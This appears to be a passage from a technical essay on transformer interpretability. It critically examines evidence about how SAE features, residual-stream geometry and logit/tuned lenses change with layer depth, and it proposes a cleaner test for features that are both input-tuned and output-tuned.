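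$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If x were spread evenly from −10 to 10 across features, only 22 per cent of them would have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The input score has a sharp cut-off too, because a token in 21st place on a feature's list counts no more than one in last place.

Pooling the layers may also make hybrids look unusually rare. Suppose that in an early layer 80 per cent of features have a high input score and 5 per cent a high output score, and that a late layer has the reverse. If the scores are independent within each layer, 4 per cent of the features in each will be high on both. When the two layers are pooled, 42.5 per cent of features are high on each score, so someone who assumes the scores are independent in the pooled data would expect 18 per cent to be high on both. The shortage of hybrids comes from the difference between the layers, but it may look like evidence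 that the two kinds of tuning exclude each other.

The most serious problem is that both scores use the same list of tokens. The neuron in OPT that activates on "weather" and promotes "patterns" is both input-tuned and output-tuned. But a feature like it would get an input score of 0, because "weather" is not among the tokens it promotes, and would appear on the output axis. The plot therefore shows that few features promote the same tokens that activate them, as expected, since words rarely follow themselves. It doesn't show whether features activated by a few specific tokens also promote a few specific tokens.

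Neuron weights give evidence that doesn't depend on token lists. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* reports the cosine between each neuron's read and write vectors, which is positive for neurons that strengthen what they read and negative for those that weaken it. The median peaks in the early-middle layers and later falls below zero, but almost every layer has many outliers that seem to behave quite differently from the average neuron. This fits a change in the proportions of strengthening and weakening neurons better than a gradual change in all neurons, though the cosine doesn't show whether the direction concerns input or output tokens.

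How much scores vary with depth also depends on the method used to describe the features. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that interprets SAE features from both the input and output sides, and compares it with a baseline called Token Change on the same 100 features, 20 from each of five layers. The standard deviation of the layers' average output scores was 0.042 for the agent and 0.123 for the baseline. Since the features were the same, much of the baseline's variation between layers must come from the method.

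### Smooth drift in the stream

Belrose and colleagues measured drift by comparing the covariance matrices of the stream at different layers of Pythia 12B. For two such matrices A and B, the similarity is

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices removes the effect of the growing norm.

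After Belrose and colleagues removed the model's two outlier dimensions, the similarity between layers' covariances declined smoothly with the distance between the layers. The last layer is often an exception, with a covariance sharply different from those of the layers before it.

A tuned lens trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. The increase tended to be smaller between layers with more similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), so these layers tend to represent predictions in similar coordinates. Apart from the final layer, the coordinates of Pythia 12B therefore seem to drift smoothly.

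But a smooth drift in the stream is weak evidence about whether the features change gradually, because each layer only adds to what is already there. In a 40-layer network whose first 20 layers write only information about the current token and whose last 20 write only predictions, the features change type abruptly after layer 20. Yet if all writes are independent and of equal size, the share of the stream's squared norm that comes from information about the current token falls gradually, from 100 per cent at layer 20 to 95 per cent at layer 21, 80 per cent at layer 25 and 50 per cent at layer 40.

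The covariance similarity wouldn't show the break either. If each layer writes in its own set of directions, the similarity between layer i and a later layer j is $\sqrt{i/j}$, which gives 0.97 between layers 19 and 20 and 0.98 between layers 20 and 21.

### Comparing real streams with independent writes

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how similar layers should be if each one simply added an independent write. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. If $H_i$ contains one centred vector per text for layer i,

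$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j) = \frac{\lVert H_j^\top H_i\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_i^\top H_i\rVert_F\,\lVert H_j^\top H_j\rVert_F}$$

Suppose all writes have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with one another. Layers i and j, where i < j, share the first i writes, so the numerator is proportional to i² and the denominator to i × j. The similarity is i/j, which is 0.95 for layers 20 and 21, and 0.5 for layers 20 and 40.

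To summarise all pairs of layers in one number, Gahtan and colleagues define an effective depth, which can be written as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}$$

The measure is 1 if all L layers are alike and L if they have nothing in common. With independent writes it is 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth and is 1.94 for 32 layers.

The researchers measured 16 models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. In 15 of them, the effective depth was even lower than the baseline for independent writes, by 20 to 44 per cent. Of the 32-layer models, Llama 3.1 8B had an effective depth of 1.47 and OLMo 2 7B had 1.15. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, at 2.30, but it also fell below the baseline when the researchers normalised each token's vector before averaging.

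The gap remained when the baseline used the measured sizes of the writes and included the embedding. When it also included the measured correlations between writes, it fell below the real values in every model. Real streams therefore change less than they would if the writes were independent, mainly because writes from different layers are correlated.

The effective depth of OLMo 2 7B is almost the same with random weights as after training, and that of Llama 3.1 8B is about 1.1 with random weights and 1.5 after training. The layers of an untrained network thus resemble one another about as much as those of a trained one, even though the untrained network has learned nothing about which tokens tend to follow others. A smooth similarity curve is therefore weak evidence that the features' functions change gradually.

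The measure is also poorly suited to detecting the shift from the current token to the next. Gahtan and colleagues average the stream over all positions in a passage before comparing layers. Over a whole passage, the current tokens and the next tokens are the same list, apart from one token at each end. In a tied model, the stream could therefore shift completely from representing current tokens to representing next tokens and keep almost the same average. Gahtan and colleagues also point out that CKA ignores rotations, and they warn that a low effective depth therefore doesn't mean that the layers do little.

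### How the lens moves the transition

Lenses measure the prediction more directly, but the logit lens has a bias that can make a gradual change look sudden. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over many positions and compared it with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages diverged by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

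A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have overall. In GPT-Neo, this bias disappears only at the very end of the network. Evidence for a token could therefore build up steadily in the residual stream even though the token tops the logit lens's ranking only in the last few layers.

The gap between fitted and logit lenses in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* also changes with depth. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and divided each network into three phases. The table shows how often each lens ranks the model's final choice first.

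| Phase | Average share of depth | Learned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Rises from 20% to 35% | About 1% |
| Second | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Third | 21% | Rises further | 30–50% |

The learned lens improves continuously across the phases. Both lenses are applied to the same vectors, so the late jump under the logit lens at least partly reflects a change in how directly W_U can decode the prediction from them.

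The three phases don't show that the layers fall into distinct types. To find them, the researchers took the directions that each layer's lens corrects most strongly and measured how similar these are between neighbouring layers. The similarity rises, levels off and then falls with depth. They then placed one boundary in each half of this curve, at the point furthest from a straight line between that half's ends. This procedure finds two boundaries even in a smooth arch. For a parabola, they would be at 25 and 75 per cent of the depth, close to the reported average of 20 and 79 per cent.

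In deeper networks, the first and third phases are only slightly longer, and the second takes up most of the additional layers. This is a better argument for real boundaries, because all three phases would grow in proportion if the curve were a simple arch that stretched with the network. But the measurement describes the lens's corrections, not the features, so each phase could still contain a mixture of types.

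The learned lens may do part of the conversion itself, so its smooth curve is weaker evidence of a gradual shift. Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing directions from the residual stream. At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they changed such directions and found that the lens's prediction and the model's responded less similarly in early layers than in later ones. The learned-lens curve is therefore least certain in its early part, where the two lenses differ most.

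### The predicted token and the main axes of variance

A measure of the whole stream may also miss the prediction because the prediction lies outside the directions in which the stream varies most. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured the angle at every layer between the stream's principal axes of variance and the row of W_U for the token the model finally predicts. For the ten instruction-tuned models among the 18 studied, the angle averaged 84 to 87 degrees over depth, depending on the set of prompts. At the final layer, it fell to about 73 degrees for questions with one-word answers and to about 81 or 82 degrees for the other two sets.

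Chance alone would produce near-orthogonality. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any one axis, and about 87 degrees with the space spanned by a dozen axes. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence for Guda's suggestion that models keep most variation away from the predicted token's direction so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token. The fall to 73 degrees is more informative, because it is far from the angle expected by chance and happens near the unembedding.

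The angles show why drift in the main axes can't be used to determine when the prediction appears. A direction at 84 degrees to those axes has only about 1 per cent of its squared length along them. The predicted token's direction could therefore strengthen early or late, gradually or suddenly, and hardly change a similarity measure dominated by the main axes.

Guda also describes a gradient, but across directions within a layer rather than across layers. After removing the predicted token's direction, he sorts the remaining directions by how much the residual stream varies along them between prompts, then divides them into bins. He regards these bins as divisions of a continuum, but a few bins can't rule out an abrupt change between them.

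His interventions show a clear difference in timing between the first and second bins, but no detectable difference between the second and third. At about 70 per cent of the depth, he scrambled the directions in one bin at every generation step. When he scrambled the highest-variance bin, the text departed from the original at the first or second token on average. When he scrambled either of the next two bins, it departed only after several tokens.

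### A test for individual features

To find out whether features blend the two kinds of tuning, one would have to score reading and writing separately. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes suitable measures. For a feature with read direction r and write direction w, they are

$$\ell_E = W_E\,r, \qquad \ell_U = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(w)$$

One list shows the tokens whose embeddings would activate the feature, and the other is the usual logit-lens list of tokens the feature promotes. If each list is scored separately, a feature that activates on "weather" and promotes "patterns" could score high on both. The scores could avoid a sharp cut-off by measuring how strongly a few tokens stand out from the rest, compared with the lists for random directions.

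One would have to plot these scores separately for each layer. Distinct types would appear as clusters whose sizes change with depth, while blended features would form a single cloud that moves with depth. Shuffling the read and write directions among a layer's features would show how many hybrid features to expect by chance.

The test would also need two training runs that differ only in whether the embeddings are tied. In the tied run, $\ell_E$ and $\ell_U$ use the same matrix, so a feature with similar read and write directions automatically gets similar lists. If the same clusters appear in the untied run, the shared matrix can't be the cause.

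To measure how much of the shift with depth comes from accumulation alone, one could keep each token's embedding, replace every block's write with an independent random vector of the same norm, and fit SAEs to the resulting residual stream. Any decline in the read scores would then come from the embedding's shrinking share of the stream. Only a steeper decline in the real model would suggest that its features change what they read.

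Low scores on both the input and output measures would still be ambiguous because, according to *From Input to Output*, neither the activating texts nor the logit-lens list reliably describes what a middle-layer feature does to the output. For those features, the test would also have to intervene on the feature and record every token whose probability changes, including tokens not on the list.
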